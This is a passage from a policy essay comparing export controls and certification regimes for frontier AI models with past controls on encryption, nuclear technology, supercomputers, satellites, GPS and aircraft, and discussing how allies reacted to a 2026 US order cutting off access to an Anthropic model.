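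The final rule still requires a licence for exports everywhere except Canada (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021), but a new exception allows many exports without one. WorldECR's *BIS publishes interim rule on surveillance / cybersecurity products* (2021) describes the exception as covering most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warns that the exception depends so much on the facts of each sale that it may help only a narrow group of exporters. A small security firm might therefore need a lawyer to determine whether it can export a tool without a licence.

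Licensing doesn't guarantee that buyers use spyware responsibly. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware under Israeli export licences, and governments used it against journalists and activists. In November 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to NSO.

### How far the comparison holds

Encryption mainly protects the person using it. A criminal can hide messages with it but can't use it to break into a hospital's network. A frontier model can help the criminal break in, but it can also help the hospital find its weaknesses first. In this respect, a model with strong hacking abilities is closer to an intrusion tool than to encryption. The case for making it widely available depends on defenders using it at least as well as attackers do.

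Encryption was also much easier to reproduce than a frontier model is. A good programmer could write something like Snuffle from a textbook, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it, but a provider can cut off a hosted model in seconds. Controls on a new closed model should therefore work better at first than controls on encryption did in 1999, though open-weight models are more like PGP.

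Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that export restrictions encourage foreign rivals, which then tend to stay in business. The 500 foreign encryption companies are evidence that restrictions encourage rivals. It is less certain that those rivals tend to last, since American companies remained dominant in much of the software industry after the controls ended. American companies might have done worse if the government had kept the controls for another decade.

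The free-speech argument is also weaker for model weights than for source code. Nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea, so weights look more like object code, which the court did not rule on. People do read a model's answers, so controls on particular dangerous outputs could bring the government closer to a First Amendment dispute. The court's complaints about unlimited discretion, open-ended delay and the lack of judicial review could apply to those controls too.

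Encryption is much easier to certify than a frontier model. AES has an exact specification, so a laboratory can give a product a known message and key and check whether it produces the right result. The same standard has lasted a quarter of a century. Nobody can write down the right answer to every request a frontier model might receive, and the model's safeguards may change several times a year. A certifier could start with the parts of an AI service that are closer to what FIPS 140 covers, such as the systems that store model weights and confirm customers' identities.

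## What happened with nuclear technology, computers, satellites and aircraft

Anyone with a copy of PGP could make another, so encryption was unusually hard to control. Reactors, supercomputers, satellites and airliners are expensive physical goods that few companies can make, yet governments have had mixed results controlling them too. Nuclear suppliers have inspected their customers for more than 60 years. The United States had to raise its limit on computer exports seven times in about eight years. Aviation regulators routinely relied on one another's certificates until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months.

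### Nuclear power: inspection as the price of supply

In 1946, Congress barred Americans from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, a wartime partner. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later and Britain followed in 1952. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for power and medicine, and that an international agency help keep it out of weapons. A 1954 law let American companies export reactors and fuel to countries that signed a cooperation agreement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957.

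The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, check what the customer does with nuclear material. National regulators, not the IAEA, certify that reactors are safe. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies, measure samples, compare the results with the records, and leave seals and cameras in place until the next visit. They aim to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is already in a form close to weapons use.

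Supplier countries add their own conditions. Under a typical American agreement, the buyer needs US consent before it enriches American uranium or extracts plutonium from used American fuel. If the buyer tests a nuclear bomb, the United States can demand its material and equipment back. The buyer knows these terms before it orders a reactor, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers had no such terms before June 2026.

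The nuclear control system took about 40 years to reach its present form, and mostly tightened after failures. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect it. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so that a buyer could not get easier terms from another seller. In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The next year, the group agreed to supply only countries that let inspectors check all their nuclear material. In 1997, the IAEA adopted an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

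Even these terms could change after a sale. In 1963, the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. A 1978 American law required inspections across India's whole nuclear programme, which India refused. American deliveries stopped, and France took over in 1982. In 2008, the suppliers exempted India from their rule, largely for political reasons.

Inspection itself is cheap. The IAEA spends around €150 million a year on it, while a single large reactor costs billions.

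Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain in which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. He argues that AI's supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one because each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This is a strong argument about chips, but the comparison with nuclear technology is much weaker for models. Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds every file can't conclude that nobody has taken a copy.

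Nuclear inspection also depended on cooperation between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, suggests that Washington could have recruited China to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states if it had not cut off China's chip supply. Chris McGuire, his guest, answers that Beijing sees arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. But McGuire accepts that rivals can cooperate on narrow safety problems, as the United States and Russia did when they quietly worked together on locks that stop a thief from arming a nuclear weapon.

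### Supercomputers and the rising limit

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their technology controls through COCOM, a committee that met in Paris from 1949 and kept a common list of restricted goods. A member could block another member's sale. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence of COCOM's effect. Central planning must also have contributed. COCOM ended in 1994, partly because members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no veto, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

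Weapons designers and codebreakers wanted supercomputers, and for years nearly all of them came from the United States and Japan. The two countries agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. Their rules measured a machine's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. By 1995, officials said laptops contained what had once counted as supercomputer technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*.

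From 1996, the most important limit on computer speed applied to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. A seller needed a licence to export any faster computer to these countries.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What ordinary machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Companies expected to sell single chips above 2,000 by early 2000 |
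| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of unrestricted computers reached about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A Pentium III chip, common in home computers, managed 930 to 2,630 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktops managed 6,000 to 12,000 by 2004 |

The Pentium III figures in the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* show that some home computers were fast enough to count as supercomputers under the 1994 definition.

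GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counted seven revisions to the limit since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limit doubled about every ten months, faster than chips were improving, so officials were loosening the policy as well as keeping up with the technology.

US officials could not tie the export limit on computers to a particular danger. In 1999, the White House said national security agencies had found no definitive line between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not. It raised the limit because it considered machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS impossible to control. Defense officials told GAO that the 2002 limit likewise depended on the market and on what the administration thought it could control. Yet computers at or below that limit could do 98 per cent of the Pentagon's own military computing.

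Industry had a good deal of influence over the last of these increases. The administration told Congress, based on a computer industry forecast, that ten companies would soon be selling servers at the 190,000 level. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The companies' commercial case was also weaker than they claimed. In 1998, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the countries under the tightest limits short of a near-ban.

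The more serious problem was that buyers could join small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because they restricted individual machines, while anyone could build a faster cluster from parts that needed no licence. Officials at Los Alamos added that a cluster is harder to run than to build, since its owners must do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. The State Department later concluded that clusters had made control impossible, while a Pentagon analysis found that they were no real substitute for a single powerful machine. Both could be right, depending on the work and on whether users, such as a weapons laboratory with patient engineers, could put up with the inconvenience.

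Some buyers evaded the rules. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. After two years of talks, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre nearby instead of returning them. The Chinese government decided when American officials could inspect computers exported to China, and by January 2002 more than 700 inspections were overdue.

In 2006 the United States changed how it measured computer performance as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated cheap, widely available machines as equal to specialised ones that mattered more to national security. The new formula counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of an ordinary machine by 0.3 and that of a vector machine,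 a type built for scientific work, by 0.9. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed ordinary machines of up to 2.5 trillion such calculations a second, but vector machines of only about 0.83 trillion.

The new limit also became outdated, though more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70, which the member countries expected to be enough for "a few years' growth". The 2006 formula had also become unsuitable for AI, because developers train models mostly with numbers much shorter than 64 bits, which the formula was designed to exclude. The newer controls on AI chips therefore use another measure.

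### How fast would a 10^26 threshold go out of date?

Belfield describes 10^26 training operations, the figure in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. He says governments intend to raise it so that it covers only a few systems.

If the computing used in training grows by a factor of *g* every year, a developer that uses 1/*k* as much as the leader will reach the leader's present level after ln *k* / ln *g* years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that training computation for top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in 14 years, or a factor of about 4.5 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach the leader's present level in about 18 months, and one with a hundredth would take about three years.

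That long-run average may be too high for the next few years. Woodward and Rogoyski think shortages of power, capital and data may be slowing growth at the frontier. If growth fell to 2.5 times a year, the same two developers would need about two and a half years and five years, respectively.

Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the amount of computation needed for a given ability. Woodward and Rogoyski say this amount halves roughly every eight months. The table combines that rate with growth of 4.5 times a year.

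| Years after the threshold is set | Operations in the largest training run | Operations needed to match the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

A single threshold can't both cover only the most advanced models and control a particular ability, such as breaking into a hardened network. The first aim requires regulators to keep raising the threshold. The second requires them to keep lowering it, because after two years a developer can get the same ability with about an eighth of the original computing. Officials in the 1990s faced the same choice and kept raising the limit, which kept the number of licences manageable but left more and more militarily useful computing uncontrolled.

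Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly and adjust it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. They point out that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. American computer rules were slower to change, because a 1997 law required the president to justify certain threshold increases to Congress and, at first, wait six months before they took effect. If the computing used in the largest training run grows 4.5 times a year, it would more than double during that wait.

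### Commercial satellites: 15 years on the munitions list

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed seconds after launch. The satellite's maker, Loral, helped investigate the crash, and another American company, Hughes, had helped after an earlier failure. Advice that makes a rocket more reliable can also make a missile more reliable. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, allegations that the two companies had transferred technology to China led the House to set up an investigative committee in 1998. Loral and Hughes later paid multimillion-dollar settlements.

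In 1998, before the committee issued its report, Congress ordered the administration to move commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list. The change took effect in March 1999. The munitions rules, known as ITAR, made no exception for small amounts of American content, so one American part could give the US government a say over where a European company sold or launched its whole satellite.

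Some foreign manufacturers responded by removing the American parts. Alcatel Space, now part of Thales Alenia Space, offered an "ITAR-free" satellite that customers could launch on cheaper Chinese rockets. But the American supplier Aeroflex later settled with the State Department over unlicensed exports of components, some of which had ended up in supposedly ITAR-free satellites.

People disagree about how much business American companies lost because of the rules. In one widely quoted estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Industry figures based on revenue show a smaller fall, from nearly two-thirds before the change to around two-fifths afterwards. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, companies attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules.

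None of these figures isolates the effect of the rules. Customers ordered only a couple of dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change the shares considerably. The telecommunications crash of 2001 also reduced demand, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. The companies in the survey had a reason to blame regulation for sales they might have lost anyway. Alcatel's decision to design satellites without American parts is better evidence that the rules mattered, because the company paid for new designs to avoid the rules.

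In 2012, the Defense and State Departments concluded that most commercial communications satellites could safely return to the dual-use list. Congress allowed the move in January 2013, and the new rules took effect in 2014. It had taken 15 years to undo part of a restriction that Congress had imposed in months. Militarily sensitive satellites stayed on the munitions list, and companies still could not export satellites to China or launch them there.

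### Satellite navigation: the Galileo decision

The United States built GPS for its armed forces and let civilians use it for free. Until May 2000, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so that an ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. This kept the best accuracy from foreign armies, but it also inconvenienced American ships and aircraft. The US Coast Guard therefore spent public money on a network of radio stations that broadcast corrections for the errors another part of the government had added.

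When President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, civilian accuracy improved to about 20 metres overnight. Less than two years later, the European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although the American deputy defence secretary had urged European governments to reconsider. Galileo began its first services in December 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion.

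Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, including Russia's revived GLONASS and China's BeiDou. They put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Europe's timing supports their argument, because it went ahead with its own system after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal. Ending that restriction evidently did not persuade Europeans that Washington would never impose another.

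European governments feared being cut off, but they also wanted contracts for their aerospace companies and a system under civilian control. GLONASS began as a Soviet military project, so Russia would probably have wanted it whatever Washington did with the civilian signal. Some of the duplication has been useful. The United States and the EU agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and a phone that can receive both now gets a more accurate position on a city street than it would from GPS alone.

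Certification could not have solved this problem. Aviation regulators approve GPS receivers for use in aircraft based on how well the equipment works, but European governments worried that someone might switch off or degrade the signal. Foreign customers of a certified American AI model would have the same worry.

### Aircraft: certificates that cross borders

A Kenyan airline can fly an American-made aircraft to Paris because French authorities accept the airworthiness certificate that Kenya issued for it. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, requires countries to recognise one another's certificates if the standards for issuing them meet an agreed minimum.

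The regulator in an aircraft manufacturer's country approves the design and then the factory, and each aircraft gets its own certificate. A country importing a new type of aircraft also approves the design, but usually relies on most of the original regulator's work and concentrates on a few points that concern it. The United States and the EU have worked this way under a formal agreement since 2011.

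Regulators can do this because much of aircraft safety is measurable. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, aviation has historical data and known ways of failing, while AI systems are new, opaque and changing quickly. Engineers must generally show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no evaluator can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model.

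The law did at least as much to spread American aviation standards as the insurers and business partners Nguyen credits. An airline cannot legally carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, even if its customers don't care about certification. Frontier AI developers have no such obligation, so Nguyen's comparison makes voluntary AI certification look more promising than it is.

#### The 737 MAX

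The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way in March 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as it had first planned. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. The software acted on one sensor at a time, and in October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

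After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, which shows that measuring a risk doesn't help much if the regulator tolerates it.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. It cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but European regulators finished their own review, with their own test flights and some different requirements, before approving the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX only in January 2023. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

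Boeing's employees checked a product their employer profited from, which is close to the conflict of interest Brundage and colleagues fear in AI auditing. The FAA's assessment also became outdated when Boeing changed the software, much as an AI audit can when a developer loosens a filter. Foreign regulators could recover from the American failure because they had their own engineers and could test the aircraft themselves. The 36 people who enforce the EU's frontier AI rules would find it much harder to repeat an American evaluation of a closed model.

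The United States and Europe kept mutual recognition after the crashes. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers in December 2020, and European regulators began examining American designs more closely, but neither side went back to certifying the other's aircraft from scratch.

### What seems to decide the outcome

| | What governments controlled | What others certified or checked | What changed the regime | How long it took | Main cost |
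|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Material, reactors and technology | That material had not gone into weapons | India's test and Iraq's secret programme | About 40 years to build | Inspections, and some buyers lost to other suppliers |
| Computers | Machines above a speed limit | Where some machines went after sale | Faster ordinary machines and clusters | Seven revisions in about eight years | Licensing, for a limit that soon went out of date |
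| Commercial satellites | Satellites and their parts | Very little | Foreign rivals and a 2012 security review | 15 years to a partial reversal | Lost sales, in disputed amounts |
| Satellite navigation | Accuracy of the civilian signal | Receivers, but not continued access | Civilian demand and ways around the errors | About ten years of degraded signals | Rival systems worth tens of billions |
| Aircraft | Which designs could carry passengers | Designs, factories and individual aircraft | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 20 months' grounding in the United States | About $20 billion for Boeing |

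Controls lasted longest where they covered a scarce physical input. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce in secret. The limits on computers failed as the hardware became widely available. Advanced AI chips are closer to nuclear material, since few companies can make them, while a published model is closer to a cluster of cheap computers.

Foreign substitutes weakened the controls on satellites and on India's reactor fuel, and Galileo gave Europeans an alternative to GPS. But the limits on computer exports collapsed even though American companies reported no lost sales to foreign rivals in the countries that mattered most. Buyers don't need a foreign seller if they can assemble a substitute from unrestricted parts. Open-weight models are both kinds of substitute for frontier AI, because the best ones come from China and anyone can run them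 on rented chips.

Countries accepted certificates from abroad most readily when inspectors could measure what they were certifying. The IAEA measures kilograms of nuclear material, and aviation regulators count failures per flight hour. AI evaluators can count the hours it takes to get past a safeguard, but they have no agreed unit for measuring unobserved behaviour.

It also matters who suffers when something goes wrong. If an airliner crashes, the passengers, the airline and the manufacturer all lose, so buyer and seller both have reason to want strict certification. If a country turns reactor fuel into a bomb, the danger falls mainly on other countries, so buyer and seller could both accept lax rules. Suppliers' governments therefore insisted on inspecting the buyer.

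A frontier model belongs in both groups. Aviation-style certification fits when a model gives a hospital bad medical advice, because the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. The nuclear approach fits better when the model helps someone break into the hospital's network, because the victim took no part in the sale. This supports the combined position, with licences for a model's hacking abilities and certificates for most other uses.

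These five cases and encryption are weak grounds for a prediction. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can illustrate at most six of them. The conditions are also easier to see once the outcomes are known. The choice of cases favours dramatic failures, because few historians study controls that work for decades without incident. Including jet engines would have made export control look better. The United States still restricts the methods for making their hottest parts, and China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between American and French companies.

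## Will other countries rely on access that can be withdrawn?

China's C919 airliner still uses partly American engines, although Washington suspended their sale for several weeks in 2025. No Chinese engine is ready to replace them, so China keeps buying them while it develops its own. Most countries are in a similar position with frontier AI. They have no equivalent of the best American models, and they have known since June 2026 that Washington can cut off their access in an afternoon.

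### Leverage and the reasons to leave

A promise is credible if whoever makes it will still want to keep it later, or will be unable to break it. An American promise never to cut off allied customers would meet neither condition. Officials who discover a dangerous flaw will want to cut off access, and they may think export law lets them.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the power a state gains by hosting the hub of a global network. The state can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Russia began building its own system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russian banks too,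 but most international payments still go through SWIFT.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that supply them. They expect each use of the chokepoint to drive customers away, and repeated use to do so faster. But a customer can protect itself without leaving. Suppose a hospital group gains $2 million a year from using the best American model instead of an open-weight one, and would lose $10 million if it suddenly lost access to the American model. For $300,000 a year, it could keep the open-weight model ready on its own servers, which would reduce the loss to $1 million. The table shows how much better off the group would be, on average, than if it used only the open-weight model.

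| Chance of a cut-off each year | American model alone | American model with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.90 million | $1.69 million |
| 5% | $1.50 million | $1.65 million |
| 25% | −$0.50 million | $1.45 million |

The fallback is worth buying once the risk of a cut-off exceeds about 3 per cent a year. Even at 25 per cent, the hospitals would remain customers, but with the fallback in place a cut-off would hurt them only a tenth as much, so the United States would lose most of its leverage. At a 5 per cent risk, the hospitals would leave only if the American model's advantage fell below $350,000 a year, which could happen as open-weight models improve.

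### The reaction in Europe

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France, five days after the order. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), he also explored ways to release the most advanced models through "trusted partners". An analyst told Fortune (2026) that Macron was using the rivalry between China and the United States to gain leverage.

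Accounts differ on whether the leaders discussed the order. Macron said he made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, while RUSI says the order did not come up and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Either way, the allies left without a guarantee. When Commerce first relaxed the order nine days later, it exempted only American institutions.

The order came at an awkward time for Europeans who wanted closer ties with Washington. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A European Commission spokesman challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU had also just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity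 agency.

Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). A new headquarters in Europe would not by itself free Anthropic from American export law, which would also cover moving the model weights there.

The European Commission had already published a larger plan, its technological sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the order (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission hadn't settled how to pay for it. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and the economist Cristina Caffarra,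 who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". The order gave the plan's supporters a better argument, but Bertuzzi notes that European governments still disagreed about how much to spend.

In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced that they would help design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The British model is unlikely to match American frontier models, though it may still be useful.

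### Did customers leave?

Rivals quickly promoted their own models as alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but the companies must have been working on the models already, because training a frontier model takes far longer than a day.

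Their best evidence of customers moving comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. The rise began about a year and a half before the order, so much of it must have other causes. OpenRouter's users also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to what a bank with a long contract will do.

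Large European companies were spreading their risk before June. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. A Taiwanese summary of these interviews, 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), adds that Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own computers to buying a painting in China and taking it home. Orange also expected its managers to spend the rest of the year obsessed with the cost of using AI. A company that moves work to a cheap open-weight model may therefore be saving money as well as protecting itself in case Washington cuts off access.

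Anthropic's sales don't suggest that customers left in large numbers. Its revenue in the third quarter, the first full one after the order, was about $17 billion, roughly 45 per cent more than in the second. Growth was slower than before, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to disappointing models, strong competition from OpenAI, Fable's data-retention terms and possibly the season. Some foreign customers may still have left, since the revenue figure is worldwide and higher American sales could have offset their departure.

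The order still gave investors reason to worry. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that customers had left. After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its probability that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from 88 to 78 per cent. It attributed the change more to what Anthropic would have to disclose to regulators than to lost demand.

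James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers now look for "less erratic sources", but he gives no figures. The clearest cases of switching involve software other than frontier AI. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with ChapsVision, and its German counterpart made a similar change. Agencies usually take months or years to choose such systems, so the order probably didn't cause either decision. Both agencies also had a European product to switch to, which most buyers of frontier AI lack.

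The June order was also a weak test of whether customers stay after losing access. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days on sale, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and the order did not apply to Anthropic's older models. A six-month ban on a model that hospitals had used for two years would be a much stronger test.

### How much independence can a country afford?

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between training a frontier model and running a capable one domestically. They estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued from $1 billion in 2027, a frontier run would cost about $12 billion by 2029. Running a model is much cheaper, because a government can download an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

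| What a country buys | Rough cost | What an American order could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Very little, once it has the weights |
| Computers to run models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Stop it buying more chips, or updates to American models |
| Staff and laboratories to test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Deny them access to closed American models |
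| A cluster of 100,000 chips for frontier training | $3 billion to $5 billion, before staff and electricity | Stop it buying chips for the next cluster |

The second estimate looks plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million at $30,000 each. Even if buildings, networking and electricity tripled that cost, $100 million would pay for about 16 such installations, which is enough for a small country's most important services but not for all its businesses.

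No single measure covers every risk, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several. A government would negotiate guarantees of access to the best American models, run open-weight models at home for sensitive work, share larger computing centres with its neighbours, and train people to operate these systems. It would also keep spending on ordinary cybersecurity, which they think buys more protection per pound than training a model would. They advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the fallback's weights on their own computers, because a government can close a download site too, and their staff should practise switching to it.

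The American government gives its own national security agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told them to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

These measures still leave countries dependent on American chips. The EU hopes to build four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each, fewer in total than the 550,000 that SpaceXAI already runs at one American site. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies may instead depend on foreign companies for other parts of the system, such as chips.

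Dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on a hosted model because it gives a country time to respond. BIS can attach legal conditions to a chip that is already in a Danish data centre, but the chip keeps working if Washington blocks sales of new ones. Danish hospitals would have several years before their equipment became badly outdated.

Countries that fall back on open-weight models would still depend on foreign governments. China could stop its companies from publishing new weights, and the United States could pressure its allies not to use them. A country that had already downloaded the weights would keep a working model, but it would fall further behind with each release it missed.

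### National gates and common standards

China controls the release of AI services through rules it published in 2023. Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that a company must pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Research and internal tools are exempt. By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Developers can read the requirements in advance, but the system also censors political content, which makes its approvals weak evidence of safety.

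Hogue-Spears reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any such policy had not stopped the most important release of the autumn. Chinese authorities have also told people to uninstall Anthropic's models. They claim that security flaws let the United States watch what users do, which would be an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

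MacCarthy instead proposes that a neutral body write standards on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them, including Chinese open-weight ones. Sites that distribute models would host only those that had passed. This would extend trusted infrastructure to a rival, and Washington would have to accept a Chinese model that met the standards.

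The United States and China have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require the two countries to test models the same way or to sell them to anyone. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

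Britain's proposal is closer to a common standard. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office's announcement lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the G20 agreed on what an independent check should include, Brazil might eventually recognise a British certificate. But the list does not include continued access, so a country could sign the compact and still cut off other signatories' access.

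### What could make access more reliable?

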